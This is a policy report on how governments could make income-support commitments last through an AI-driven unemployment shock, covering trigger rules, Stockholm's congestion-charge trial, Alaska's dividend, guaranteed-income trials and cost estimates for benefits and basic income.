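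The pledge becomes expensive only when the company can best afford lawyers to escape it, which is the time inconsistency problem again. OpenAI's history is a partial test. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. In 2025, long before any windfall arrived, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares because it needed investors' money, and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent. A pledge is safer if someone outside the company must consent to any change and has the funds to go to court. It should also take effect early, with small payments, so that the company gets used to paying.

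### Whether promises to pay last longer

People seem likely to defend a promise that pays them and attack one that costs them. The German and British cases fit this pattern, since politicians undid rules that hurt pensioners and drivers. US Social Security has paid monthly pensions without a break since 1940.

But promises to pay also fail, usually with less public attention. Extended Benefits has been law for more than 50 years, yet a technical change in 1980 helped to cut off payments 40 years later. Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed, and Canada's carbon rebate ended along with the charge that funded it. Alaska's constitution has protected the capital of the state's oil fund since 1976, but the formula for residents' yearly dividend is in ordinary law, and since 2016 the state has paid less than the formula requires.

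The cases support the narrower claim that a commitment lasts when the people who would lose from breaking it are numerous, stay in the group permanently and know what they would lose. Pensioners meet all three conditions. Unemployed people on extended benefits are few at most times, hope to leave the group soon and may never have heard of the look-back. If an AI shock produced a large group who did not expect to work again, they might behave more like pensioners. The evidence for even this claim is thin, because it comes from a handful of well-known cases, and most of the rules among them that imposed losses affected older people, who vote in large numbers.

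*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) considers whether promised incomes would survive if AI made most labour worthless. One worry is that democracy and welfare states grew partly because elites needed workers, so a basic income might depend on the goodwill of elites who no longer needed them. On this view, owning capital gives citizens a stronger guarantee than being promised a payment. The paper also gives the counterargument that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Both sides could be right about different periods, since today's transfers exist in societies where most voters still work. Public funds that hold AI shares would depend less on a yearly promise, though Alaska shows that a legislature can protect a fund and still reduce what it pays out.

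### The triggers that AI companies proposed in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed matching the government's response to the severity of the shock, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. It chose this measure because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly. The first tier covers unemployment of about 5 per cent with rapid turnover, the second about 10 per cent, and the third a rate above historical peaks. The second tier adds longer unemployment insurance, help for particular industries, and government rules to slow job displacement across all companies at once. For the third, the company lists possible taxes and payments but does not yet recommend any.

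Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, the share of people in the labour force and labour's share of national income, since jobs can get worse without disappearing. It criticises Extended Benefits for starting late and unevenly, and suggests making extensions automatic and the same in every state. It distinguishes a temporary shock, which needs temporary support, from a lasting fall in demand for labour. If the fall is lasting, some early measures, such as tax credits for keeping staff, could do harm by tying income more tightly to jobs.

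The tiers are scenarios more than legal thresholds, and most recessions fall in the gap between 5 and 10 per cent. Since 1948 the monthly US unemployment rate has reached 10 per cent in only three episodes, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020, and in 2009 it stayed there for one month. A law triggered only at 10 per cent would have missed most of the damage of the Great Recession.

OpenAI put forward its own version in April. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests first making existing programmes work at scale, then defining support that expands when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* lists more flexible unemployment benefits, fast cash assistance and training vouchers, all of which would start automatically and end once conditions stabilised. OpenAI's summary gives no indicator or number, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*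 (2026) calls the ideas early and exploratory.

Part of OpenAI's package would help workers affected by displacement in particular industries. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that this repeats the narrow eligibility of Trade Adjustment Assistance. A trigger based on disruption caused by AI would also require proof that AI was the cause, a difficulty like the one with Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions. Anthropic avoids this problem by using the unemployment rate, whatever the cause.

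### A trigger on the eighteen-month path

In the earlier example, unemployment climbs steadily from 4.5 to 10 per cent over 18 months. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule for spotting recessions early. It signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least half a percentage point above the lowest such average in the past year.

In month one the three-month average is 4.60 per cent, because two of its three months come from before the rise. It is 4.81 in month two and 5.11 in month three. These averages are 0.10, 0.31 and 0.61 points above the 4.5 per cent low, so the rule triggers in month three. The official figure comes out in month four.

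The table compares it with rules that take effect when the monthly rate reaches a fixed level. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated the 5.5, 6.5 and 8.5 per cent levels, among others. The last column assumes a US labour force of 170 million.

| Rule | Fires in month | Unemployment then | Extra people out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point above the past year's low | 3 | 5.4% | 1.6 million |
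| 5.5 per cent | 4 | 5.7% | 2.1 million |
| 6.5 per cent | 7 | 6.6% | 3.6 million |
| 8.5 per cent | 14 | 8.8% | 7.3 million |
| 10 per cent | 18 | 10.0% | 9.4 million |

The half-point rule gives 15 months more warning than the 10 per cent rule, which is longer than Roosevelt needed to pass Social Security. If unemployment peaked at 9.9 per cent, the 10 per cent rule would never be triggered.

Rules that trigger early give false alarms, as the half-point rule did in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed. State-level versions are more prone to them because state figures are noisy and get revised. In the simulations, unemployment often stayed level or fell after a state rule had fired. After the national rule fired, state unemployment never fell over the next six months, and in about half the cases it rose by at least a point. An early national rule therefore suits cheap measures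 that a government can withdraw, such as longer benefits.

The half-point rule can also miss a slow shock. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points a month, it would never be more than 0.48 points above its level a year before. After ten years it would have risen by 4.8 points without triggering the rule. Hiring freezes could cause a slow rise like this, especially if discouraged graduates stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed. A second trigger set at a fixed unemployment rate would detect the slow rise, but only a measure of employment would reflect the graduates who had stopped looking.

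Deciding when to stop aid is as hard as deciding when to start it. Suppose unemployment reaches 10 per cent in month 18 and stays there, as it might if AI had permanently reduced the demand for labour. By month 30, unemployment would have been near 10 per cent throughout the comparison year, so the half-point rule would switch off. The 6.5 per cent trigger in Extended Benefits would last longer, but its look-back would end payments at about month 40, while unemployment was still 10 per cent.

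Neither a half-point rule nor a 10 per cent rule shows that AI caused the rise in unemployment. Both would also be triggered after an oil shock or a rise in interest rates. This hardly matters for payments to unemployed people, who need the money whatever the cause, but it matters for a tax on AI companies, which would argue that they were paying for a recession they did not cause. A tax could use a trigger based on profits, as the Windfall Clause does. A government that insists on a jobs test could require output to be growing while unemployment rises, which would rule out most ordinary recessions. That test would be slower, because output figures come quarterly and statisticians revise them.

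### Designing a trigger, in order

1. **Indicator.** Choose a figure that statisticians already publish and that counts the people the measure is for. Replay it through past downturns, including the months when claimants moved from one programme to another, since that is where Extended Benefits failed. Recorded data are harder to argue with than forecasts, though they jump about more, so use an average of several months.
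2. **Threshold.** Set a low one for cheap, reversible support and higher ones for costlier steps. Several small steps attract less resistance than one large one. Bosworth and Weaver warn that Italy's plan to review its pension formula once a decade would have required very large cuts each time.
3. **Certification.** Name the published series in the law and let the statistical office's release start the clock, with no minister's signature. Protect the head of that office. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the agency that produces the US unemployment rate, hours after a weak jobs report. A second source, such as benefit claims or payroll tax records, makes tampering easier to spot.
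4. **Funding.** Put the authority to spend in the same law, and let the national government pay the full cost, as Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, propose for Extended Benefits. Legislators may object that the rule adds to forecast spending. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that, compared with what Congress ends up spending in recessions anyway, the extra cost is close to zero.
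5. **Exit.** Use a different rule to stop than to start. Payments might continue until unemployment has stayed below a set level for six months, and people already receiving them could keep their remaining weeks. If the rate is still high after two years, require a vote on a permanent scheme and keep paying until legislators have held it.

The law should also say how to override it, because sometimes a government will be right to do so. When two American banks failed in March 2023, regulators protected depositors above the insured limit by using an exception already written into banking law, whereas the Swiss had to improvise one. An override for an AI trigger could require a recorded vote and a published reason, and expire after six months.

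### Signs that a commitment will not hold

Few of these commitments broke without warning. Planners can check their own draft for the same weaknesses.

| Symptom | Where it appeared | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The first painful step falls just before a close election | Germany, 2008 | Start with smaller steps, well before the campaign |
| A party likely to govern next has campaigned against the rule | Germany, 1998 | Get its agreement first, and keep a joint working group as Sweden did |
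| An essential part still awaits a law | Swiss liquidity backstop | Do not describe the scheme as ready until that law has passed |
| Ministers can dismiss the person who certifies the figure | Canada, before the first report | A fixed term and a second published source |
| The rule has no upper limit | Fuel duty escalator | Set a maximum in the law |
| Forecasts count on money that ministers keep giving up | British fuel duty freeze | Publish a second forecast without it |
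| Those who must share the cost can opt out | Extended Benefits | Full national funding |
| The people it protects have never heard of it | Extended Benefits | Tell them the rule, the amount and the date in every benefit letter |

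## Using trials and early benefits to build support

Pensioners defend their pensions partly because they already receive them. A government preparing for an AI shock has no such group, because the people it plans to help have received nothing yet. It could start part of the measure early, as a trial or a small permanent benefit, so that people can judge it from experience. In several cases, public opinion changed far more after a measure began than during the years of argument before it, which suggests a limit to how much support a government can win in advance.

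### Stockholm's congestion charge

In 2002 the Social Democratic mayor of Stockholm promised no road tolls before the next election. The party won, but it needed the Greens' support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a congestion charge, a fee for driving into or out of the inner city at busy times. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes the furious debate that followed. Opponents called for a referendum because they were confident of winning it. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed this, since people could vote for the party and against the charge. The politicians scheduled the vote for September 2006, after the trial.

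| Survey | Situation | Would vote for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68% |

The percentages leave out people who answered "don't know". The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was usually about three points higher than in the county.

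Stockholm's congestion charge trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, drivers paid between €1 and €2 each time they crossed the boundary of the charging zone on a weekday, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent. The city switched the charge off before the referendum, in which 53 per cent of valid votes were for keeping it.

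The parties that had opposed the charge won the general election held at the same time as the referendum. But every national party had promised to follow the result, so the new government brought the charge back in 2007. It committed the revenue to a motorway bypass, as part of a ten-year investment package worth about €10 billion. By 2013 the former opponents had agreed to raise the charge.

T&E's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* points out that Edinburgh voted before drivers had experienced a charge, and a clear majority rejected it. T&E campaigns for cleaner transport and favours such charges. In a more persuasive comparison, Eliasson and a colleague found that people in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, viewed charging much as Stockholmers had before the trial. Of the factors they studied, only experience of the charge could explain why Stockholmers were now so much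 more favourable.

### Why Stockholmers changed their minds

In Eliasson's surveys, belief in the benefits of the charge rose only slightly when the trial began and had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. These results do not support the view of most commentators that drivers came round mainly because they had underestimated the benefits and then saw emptier roads.

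Self-interest does not explain the change either, since support rose from 15 to 53 per cent among drivers who often paid the charge. People were also often unaware of how they had changed. Those who cut their car trips did not notice about three-quarters of the reduction, and more than half of those who became more positive during the trial said they had not changed their minds.

Eliasson offers other explanations. People may resist change in either direction, which would explain why they first opposed introducing the charge and later opposed removing it. Some had feared crowded trains and technical breakdowns that never came. The referendum and the deal between the parties also addressed the strongest complaint, that the mayor had broken a promise. Spending the money on a road showed drivers that the charge was not an attack on them.

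He thinks the best explanation is that people had no settled view of congestion charges, so they based one on their opinions about a subject they did care about, such as taxes, personal freedom or the environment. Once the argument died down, they could judge the charge as an ordinary traffic measure. He admits that this is an interpretation. Press coverage also became more favourable, with the share of positive articles rising from 3 to 42 per cent. Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues, in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, found that press and public opinion shifted at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether either led the other.

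Support for the charge fell before the trial, most of all among people who did not expect to pay. The transport researcher Phil Goodwin has described the same pattern in other cities, where a general idea has fair support, loses it when the details appear and regains it after the measure starts. The large majorities for taxing AI companies in 2026 polls are for general ideas, so a ministry should plan for support to fall and try to secure enough acceptance to start a measure rather than wait for a settled majority.

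### A trial that lost support

In January 1974, during an oil shortage, the United States began a two-year trial of year-round daylight saving time. Support in polls fell from 79 per cent before the trial to 42 per cent after the first winter. Parents saw their children leave for school in the dark, but no one could see the small saving in fuel. Congress restored standard time for the following winter.

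In Stockholm, by contrast, traffic eased as soon as the charge began. Experiencing a measure builds support for it if people notice the benefits before the costs, or at least at the same time. A government planning an AI dividend could make the first payment before any new tax raises prices, to avoid the problem Canada had with its carbon charge.

### How a benefit creates its own defenders

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way an existing policy changes public opinion and creates groups that defend or attack it. Campbell's (2012) review of the research attributes these effects to a programme's design, including how large and visible its benefits are and how easily people can trace them to the government. The effects can be negative when a programme gives people the message that they are worth less than other citizens.

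The clearest evidence on whether benefits win more support when people can trace them to the government comes from two American job programmes in the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired unemployed people and paid them directly, while the Public Works Administration subsidised private employers. In *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, Hamel (2024) found that the first won votes for the Democrats, who had created it, and that the second had no detectable effect. A wage subsidy paid through employers after an AI shock might therefore protect jobs without winning the government much support.

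#### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed it, expected recipients to defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use part of the fund's earnings to balance the budget. According to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*, 83 per cent said no.

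The dividend's defenders have been less successful since oil revenue fell. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment from $2,052 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Voters were still strongly attached to the dividend in 2017. BIEN's *US survey shows majority support for Permanent Fund Dividend* (2017) reports that 84 per cent of 1,004 Alaskan voters surveyed that year agreed that residents were entitled to an equal share as owners of the fund. If the state had to choose, most preferred a new income tax to ending the dividend, including 58 per cent of people in households earning over $100,000. The survey's sponsor, the Economic Security Project, promotes cash payments, so the wording may have favoured the dividend.

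In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the full dividend under the legal formula, but the legislature kept paying less. It set the latest payment at $1,000, plus $200 for energy relief (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Keithley (2026), an advocate of larger dividends, writes in the column *PFD cuts leave money on the table* that the formula would have produced about $3,900. Walker, who is running for governor again, has proposed ending the programme with a final payment of $10,000 each (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). Recipients have so far kept the dividend from being abolished, but not from being cut.

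#### The 2021 child tax credit

In 2021 Congress raised the US child tax credit from $2,000 to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for older children, and made the full amount available to the poorest families. The government paid half the credit in monthly instalments from July to December. Many Democrats expected the payments to be so popular with parents that Congress would have to continue them, but Congress let the expansion lapse. Child poverty rose from 5.2 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022.

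Dandekar's *Expanded Child Tax Credit Research Summary*, which draws on 32 surveys with 42,862 interviews, found that recipients were more favourable to President Biden and the Democrats while the payments were arriving, but that this advantage disappeared once they stopped. Morning Consult's *Gauging the Impact of the Expanded Child Tax Credit’s Expiration* (2022) found that Biden's approval among recipients fell 13 points between December and February, to 43 per cent. That poll included only about 360 recipients, and his approval was also falling among other voters, though less sharply.

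Losing the expanded Child Tax Credit may have hurt families' confidence for longer than the payments lasted. Brookings' *The loss of the 2021 expanded Child Tax Credit deepened economic pessimism* (2026) compares families that lost different amounts. Each $1,000 lost lowered a standard index of consumer confidence by about 1.7 points, and the effect lasted through 2024. The families also became more pessimistic about the government's economic policies. Confidence had risen when the payments began, but by less, and that estimate is much less certain. A temporary benefit could therefore leave people trusting the government less than if it had paid nothing.

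The credit had other problems besides its short duration. Democrats had put it into a pandemic relief law with little debate, so the public never heard the case for keeping it, as Washington Monthly's *Nancy Pelosi on the Child Tax Credit* (2021) argued. In Navigator Research's *Framing the Expanded Child Tax Credit Debate*, only half of parents said they had received it, although almost all low- and middle-income families were eligible. The Economic Security Project's *Child Tax Credit Report* concedes that its coalition never agreed on a message; some members wanted to talk about poverty and others about working families. It also concludes that six months was too short for parents to come to rely on the money.

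Opponents also had principled objections. A YouGov poll for American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that only 28 per cent of voters wanted the larger credit to be permanent and to go to all families whether or not they worked, according to Brown. American Compass also asked people who supported the credit for one year, but not permanently, for their main reason for not wanting it to be permanent. Thirty-nine per cent feared dependence on government, 37 per cent thought it unaffordable and 20 per cent wanted more evidence.

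#### Guaranteed-income trials

The largest test of whether cash changes political opinion is a US trial run by OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund. Charities gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the larger payments made no significant difference to voting, party loyalty, policy opinions or trust in institutions. Recipients felt slightly warmer towards their state governor, perhaps because they were in a better mood.

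With groups of this size, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so it is unlikely to have missed a large effect. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the paper on the trial, reports that some recipients came to see work as more important, including as a condition for receiving government help. Three years of payments did not lead recipients to campaign for more. But the money did not come from the government, so recipients had no policy to defend or politician to credit.

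In a trial in 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. Recipients later reported more trust in politicians and the courts than a comparison group did, but fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey. The government did not continue the payments after the trial.

### What the schemes had and lacked

| Scheme | What people saw | Duration | Recipients | Source |
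|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska dividend | A yearly payment with its own name | Since 1982 | Every long-term resident, as an owner | The state's oil fund |
| 2021 child tax credit | Monthly deposits, under a tax term | Six months | Most families with children | Federal government |
| OpenResearch trial | Monthly cash | Three years | 1,000 scattered individuals | Charities |
| Works Progress Administration | A public job and wage | Eight years | Unemployed workers | Federal government |

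Of the four schemes, only Alaska's combined visible payments, a long life, an identifiable group of recipients and an obvious source of money. Its recipients have also defended it the longest. Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most, though Hamel's comparison is good evidence that the source matters. Alaskans also see the dividend as a return on something they own, so the question of whether they deserve it doesn't arise.

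### Capital accounts and the case for starting early

Anthropic proposes giving every American an investment account while unemployment is still around 5 per cent. The federal government already puts $1,000 into accounts for children born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would extend the accounts first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, let people withdraw money for retraining or moving, and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. It argues that the accounts must start before disruption is visible because they grow slowly, and accepts that they would not help people who lose their jobs soon.

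A single deposit *D* that earns a real return of *r* a year is worth *D* × (1 + *r*)^*n* after *n* years. The table shows the value of a $1,000 deposit over time, in today's prices and before fees.

| Real return | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,159 | $1,806 |
| 5% | $1,276 | $2,653 |
| 7% | $1,403 | $3,870 |

At a 5 per cent annual return, $1,000 deposited 20 years before the money is needed would grow to $2,653. A government that waited until five years before would have to deposit $2,079 to reach the same amount. The income would still be small, because $2,653 would yield about $133 a year without touching the capital. Matching a basic income of $12,000 a year would take $240,000, or a deposit of about $90,000 two decades earlier.

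So the size of the deposits matters more than when they start. Holding AI shares has the separate advantage of acting as insurance, because the shares would probably gain value if workers lose out. But they are already expensive, and an AI company has an interest in a policy that creates more buyers for them.

Starting early also doesn't guarantee political support. Britain's Labour government gave every child born from September 2002 an account worth at least £250, locked until age 18. A new government stopped the payments in 2010, ten years before the first child could withdraw anything, and met little resistance. Hundreds of thousands of young adults later failed to claim their accounts. To win defenders, an account needs regular statements and something people can use within a few years, such as Anthropic's withdrawals for retraining.

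### Choices in designing a trial

A trial can pay randomly chosen individuals or a whole town. Random selection gives a cleaner measurement and costs less, with OpenResearch's payments totalling about $40 million, but most neighbours never notice such a trial. Paying 50,000 adults in one town $500 a month for two years would cost $600 million, and would show how shops, employers and non-recipients nearby react. Small trials are poorly suited both to measuring effects and to showing how a community reacts. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (2023) describes the trial in Stockton, California, which paid 131 people and compared them with 200 others. With groups that small, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question.

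A trial's length should depend on how quickly people feel its effects. Seven months was enough for a traffic charge, but people need longer to adjust their plans to a new income. Two or three years is a reasonable minimum for a payment trial, and it should not end in the run-up to an election.

The organisers should publish what would count as success before they start. Stockholm's planners forecast that traffic would fall by 16 per cent over the charging day, and the comparable measured fall was 20 per cent. For an income trial, the criteria might be a maximum fall in hours worked, a cost per household and a minimum level of support among non-recipients. Opponents should choose at least one of these criteria. OpenResearch filed an analysis plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, setting out how it would test for political effects. Evidence can address worries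 about dependence, but it will not persuade people who object on principle to giving money without requiring work.

If the trial ends in a vote, the government must decide who votes. The result of Stockholm's vote on its congestion charge depended on which municipalities were included. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, and the combined votes went against the charge. Those municipalities had conservative or liberal majorities and polls showing opposition, so their voters did not represent the region. Settling the voting area before the trial would have prevented the dispute. The parties should also say beforehand whether they will follow the result.

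Trials suit benefits and modest charges. A government cannot break up a company as a seven-month trial, and firms may avoid a temporary windfall tax by delaying profits until it ends.

### How trials backfire

People may conclude that the government has already decided. Gothenburg, in Sweden, introduced a congestion charge in 2013 without a trial like Stockholm's, as its share of a transport funding deal with the national government. In an advisory referendum in 2014, about 57 per cent voted against the charge, but the council kept it because the investment depended on the revenue. A ministry gives the same impression if it signs ten-year contracts for a "trial" payment system or spends the expected income in advance. Stockholm avoided this by switching its charge off before people voted.

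Opponents of a national scheme can also cite a trial's unwelcome results after it ends. Jain Family Institute's *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* reports that 18 months of payments in Compton, California, lowered household income apart from the transfers, and that there were signs families were paying off debt. Opponents can quote the fall in income and leave out the debt repayment. Organisers can't prevent this, but the fall will be less of a surprise if they have said in advance how large a drop in earnings they expect.

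A trial's source of funding can also weaken public support. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to policy trials and evaluations. Governments short of money will be tempted to accept it, but people may distrust a favourable result paid for by an AI company, and the OpenResearch trial suggests that private money will not build support for a public programme. Companies could pay into a fund that a public body controls, and the state could put its own name on the payments to participants.

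The hardest objection, which Eliasson raises, is that it may be unethical to advise politicians to act against public opinion on the grounds that voters will approve afterwards. People may approve later only because they have got used to a policy or think it inevitable, and a government could use the expectation of later approval to justify almost anything. Stockholm's politicians could answer this objection better after the referendum, because residents had the chance to end the charge and chose not to.

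## Preparing for large-scale job loss

A finance or labour ministry preparing for the loss of millions of jobs needs a plan that covers benefits, taxes, computer systems and public debate together. According to the Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, which launched a catalogue of proposals, governments have no such plan. Most of the detailed proposals are American, so a ministry elsewhere would need to use its own figures.

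### The measures on offer

Anthropic's framework is the easiest to turn into a plan because it matches measures to the unemployment rate. For unemployment of about 5 per cent, it proposes wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, employer-linked training grants, and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them. These would run alongside the capital accounts.

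At about 10 per cent, it proposes longer unemployment insurance and "basic needs relief", a monthly payment for people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job after a documented search. This payment would reach the jobless graduates whom payroll records miss.

The third tier begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks", which is too vague for a law because the US rate reached 14.8 per cent in April 2020 and about 25 per cent in 1933. In this tier Anthropic would let benefits last longer but move them towards the same amount for everyone, because paying people in proportion to a wage they lost years ago is hard to defend. It lists basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes as candidates for study, and favours more public spending on care, teaching and similar work.

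OpenAI wants employers to turn productivity gains into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. It also proposes health and retirement benefits that people keep when they change jobs. OpenAI's most specific idea, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, is to run temporary trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay or output. Successful trials would lead to a permanently shorter week or extra paid leave.

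Wiltshire and Chang call Australia's flat unemployment payment "punitively low". They suggest considering time-limited insurance linked to previous earnings, early access to compulsory retirement savings, and a Danish-style system that makes dismissal easier but supports people well between jobs. Workers could also draw on personal training accounts funded by governments, employers and the workers themselves.

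Other proposals would slow the job losses. Anthropic's second tier includes rules on the pace of displacement, which it wants to cover every company because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Brookings calls such measures "brakes" and finds that US states already have some. In 2025 Illinois banned replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals with AI, and other states are considering similar protections for truck drivers and media workers.

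### What income support would cost

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the US labour force at 170.7 million in October. At that size, a rise in the unemployment rate from 4.5 to 10 per cent would add 9.4 million unemployed people, which matches the earlier figure. State benefits have averaged roughly $450 a week in recent years, so paying the average benefit to all 9.4 million for a year would cost about $220 billion (9.4 million × $450 × 52).

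That estimate is sensitive to its inputs:

| Change to the estimate | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| None | $220 billion |
| Unemployment starts at 4.0 per cent, the November 2026 rate | $240 billion |
| Benefits reach only 3 in 10 of the extra unemployed | $66 billion |
| The average benefit is $800 a week | $390 billion |

The third row is close to how the system works now. Andrew Stettner of the Century Foundation, a think tank, says in a release from the Office of Rep. Beyer that core unemployment insurance covers only 3 in 10 jobless workers. The share usually rises in a recession, when more of the unemployed have been laid off. If it didn't rise, about 6.6 million of the newly unemployed would get nothing. The last row matters because AI may displace well-paid office workers. For someone who earned $1,600 a week, $450 would replace 28 per cent of their pay and $800 would replace half.

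The bureau counts 275.7 million civilians aged 16 and over living outside institutions, about 9 million of whom are 16 or 17. For 265 million adults, a basic income of $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, slightly more than the earlier estimate.

The basic income therefore costs more than 14 times as much as the unemployment benefit but pays a newly unemployed person $231 a week, about half as much. But it also reaches people any eligibility test would miss, such as those whose hours have fallen or who have stopped looking for work.

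The gap between the costs of the two policies narrows once people count what they would get back. About 154 million people would still have jobs at 10 per cent unemployment. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay about $1,430 a year for the unemployment benefit. For the basic income, each would pay $20,700 and receive $12,000, a net cost of $8,700, or about six times the cost of the unemployment benefit. A ministry should publish both figures.

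AI companies could pay only part of this at the tax rates now under discussion. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax the value of tokens (the units in which companies measure AI use) at 2 per cent or AI revenue at 3 per cent, whichever raised more. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as housing and elder care. Raising $220 billion at 3 per cent would take $7.3 trillion of taxable revenue, nearly a quarter of US national output. The rate would have to rise very steeply, or other taxpayers would have to contribute.

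### Objections, replies and the consent each measure needs

The usual objection to generous benefits is that they discourage work. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, replies that research generally finds limited effects, and that the worry matters less if jobs become permanently scarce. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to stop people looking for work. These studies are good evidence about temporary extensions in a slump, but weaker evidence about payments lasting many years, which nobody has tried on this scale. Extending benefits needs little public consent at first, but more with each renewal.

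Shorter hours could share out the remaining work. Spreading the work of 90 people over 95.5, which would undo a 5.5-point rise in unemployment, would cut a 40-hour week to about 37.7 hours. But an unemployed software developer can't fill the hours a nurse gives up. OpenAI's version, a cut from 40 hours to 32 with the same output, avoids this problem because it creates no vacancies. It requires each hour to produce 25 per cent more, and an employer with that gain could instead dismiss a fifth of the staff, so the measure depends on employers giving up the saving. Few will do so willingly, and according to Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025), Senator Sanders's bill for a 32-hour week was unlikely to get far in Congress.

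Critics can say that brakes raise prices while foreign companies automate anyway. Foreign competition matters less for work that has to happen locally, such as driving and much teaching, which is where the states have started. A bigger problem is that a rule against layoffs can't protect jobs that companies never advertise, and it may make employers more reluctant to hire. Brakes need consent from customers as well as employers, and in the conjoint experiment on AI and offshoring, people cared about prices at least as much as jobs. Anthropic's case for slowing down rests on economic theory in which the tools for compensating people who lose out are imperfect, so a government that can pay people promptly has less need of brakes.

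The other measures vary widely in the consent they need. The evidence in the first three rows is from Anthropic's framework.

| Measure | Main objection | Reply | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Results in Canada and Germany were less encouraging than in the US | Run it for a fixed period and evaluate it | Low |
| Retraining | Traditional government courses have a mixed record | Fund short courses tied to employers who are hiring | Low |
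| Tax credits for keeping staff | They can prop up weak firms and attract fraud | Pay only when staff move to different roles, and stop if the fall in demand for labour is lasting | Low, if auditors check claims |
| Basic needs relief | Some recipients have never paid in | Require a job search, and pay more to people who take jobs in shortage areas | Moderate |
| Early access to retirement savings | People will be poorer in old age | Limit the amount and keep it for hardship | Low, since the money is theirs |
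| Danish-style dismissal rules | Employers may gain before workers do | Start the better benefits first | High among unions |
| Basic income | Most of the money goes to people who still have jobs | Taxes recover much of it from the better-off | Very high |

New Zealand's experience suggests that even earnings-linked insurance, the first idea on the Grattan list, can fail for lack of consent. In 2022 its government proposed paying laid-off workers 80 per cent of their wages for up to seven months. Unions and the main business federation had helped design the scheme, but workers and employers would each have paid a levy of about 1.4 per cent of wages. The opposition called the levy a jobs tax. The government shelved the plan in 2023, when living costs were rising quickly, and its successor dropped it.

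Schemes that cover only workers displaced by AI cost less than broader ones, but they can be far too small. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal for Automation Adjustment Assistance, modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance and initially funded at about $700 million a year. That would be about $75 a year each for 9.4 million people, though the proposal would let the budget grow with displacement. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead favours helping people who lose a job for any reason.

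### Delivery in the pandemic

Unemployed people judge a scheme by whether the money arrives. During the pandemic the United States paid extra benefits through state unemployment offices, many of which ran old software. Anthropic notes that these systems were overwhelmed by the number of claims, took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of the benefits paid, was lost to fraud. The British furlough scheme, which relied on payroll records, lost much less.

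Old software also made the policy harder to defend. Some members of Congress wanted to replace each person's lost wages, but state computers couldn't calculate individual amounts quickly. Congress therefore added a flat $600 a week to every unemployment benefit from spring to July 2020, and most recipients got more than they had earned at work. Opponents said the government was paying people to stay at home. Congress later approved a smaller supplement, which about half the states ended early, in the summer of 2021.

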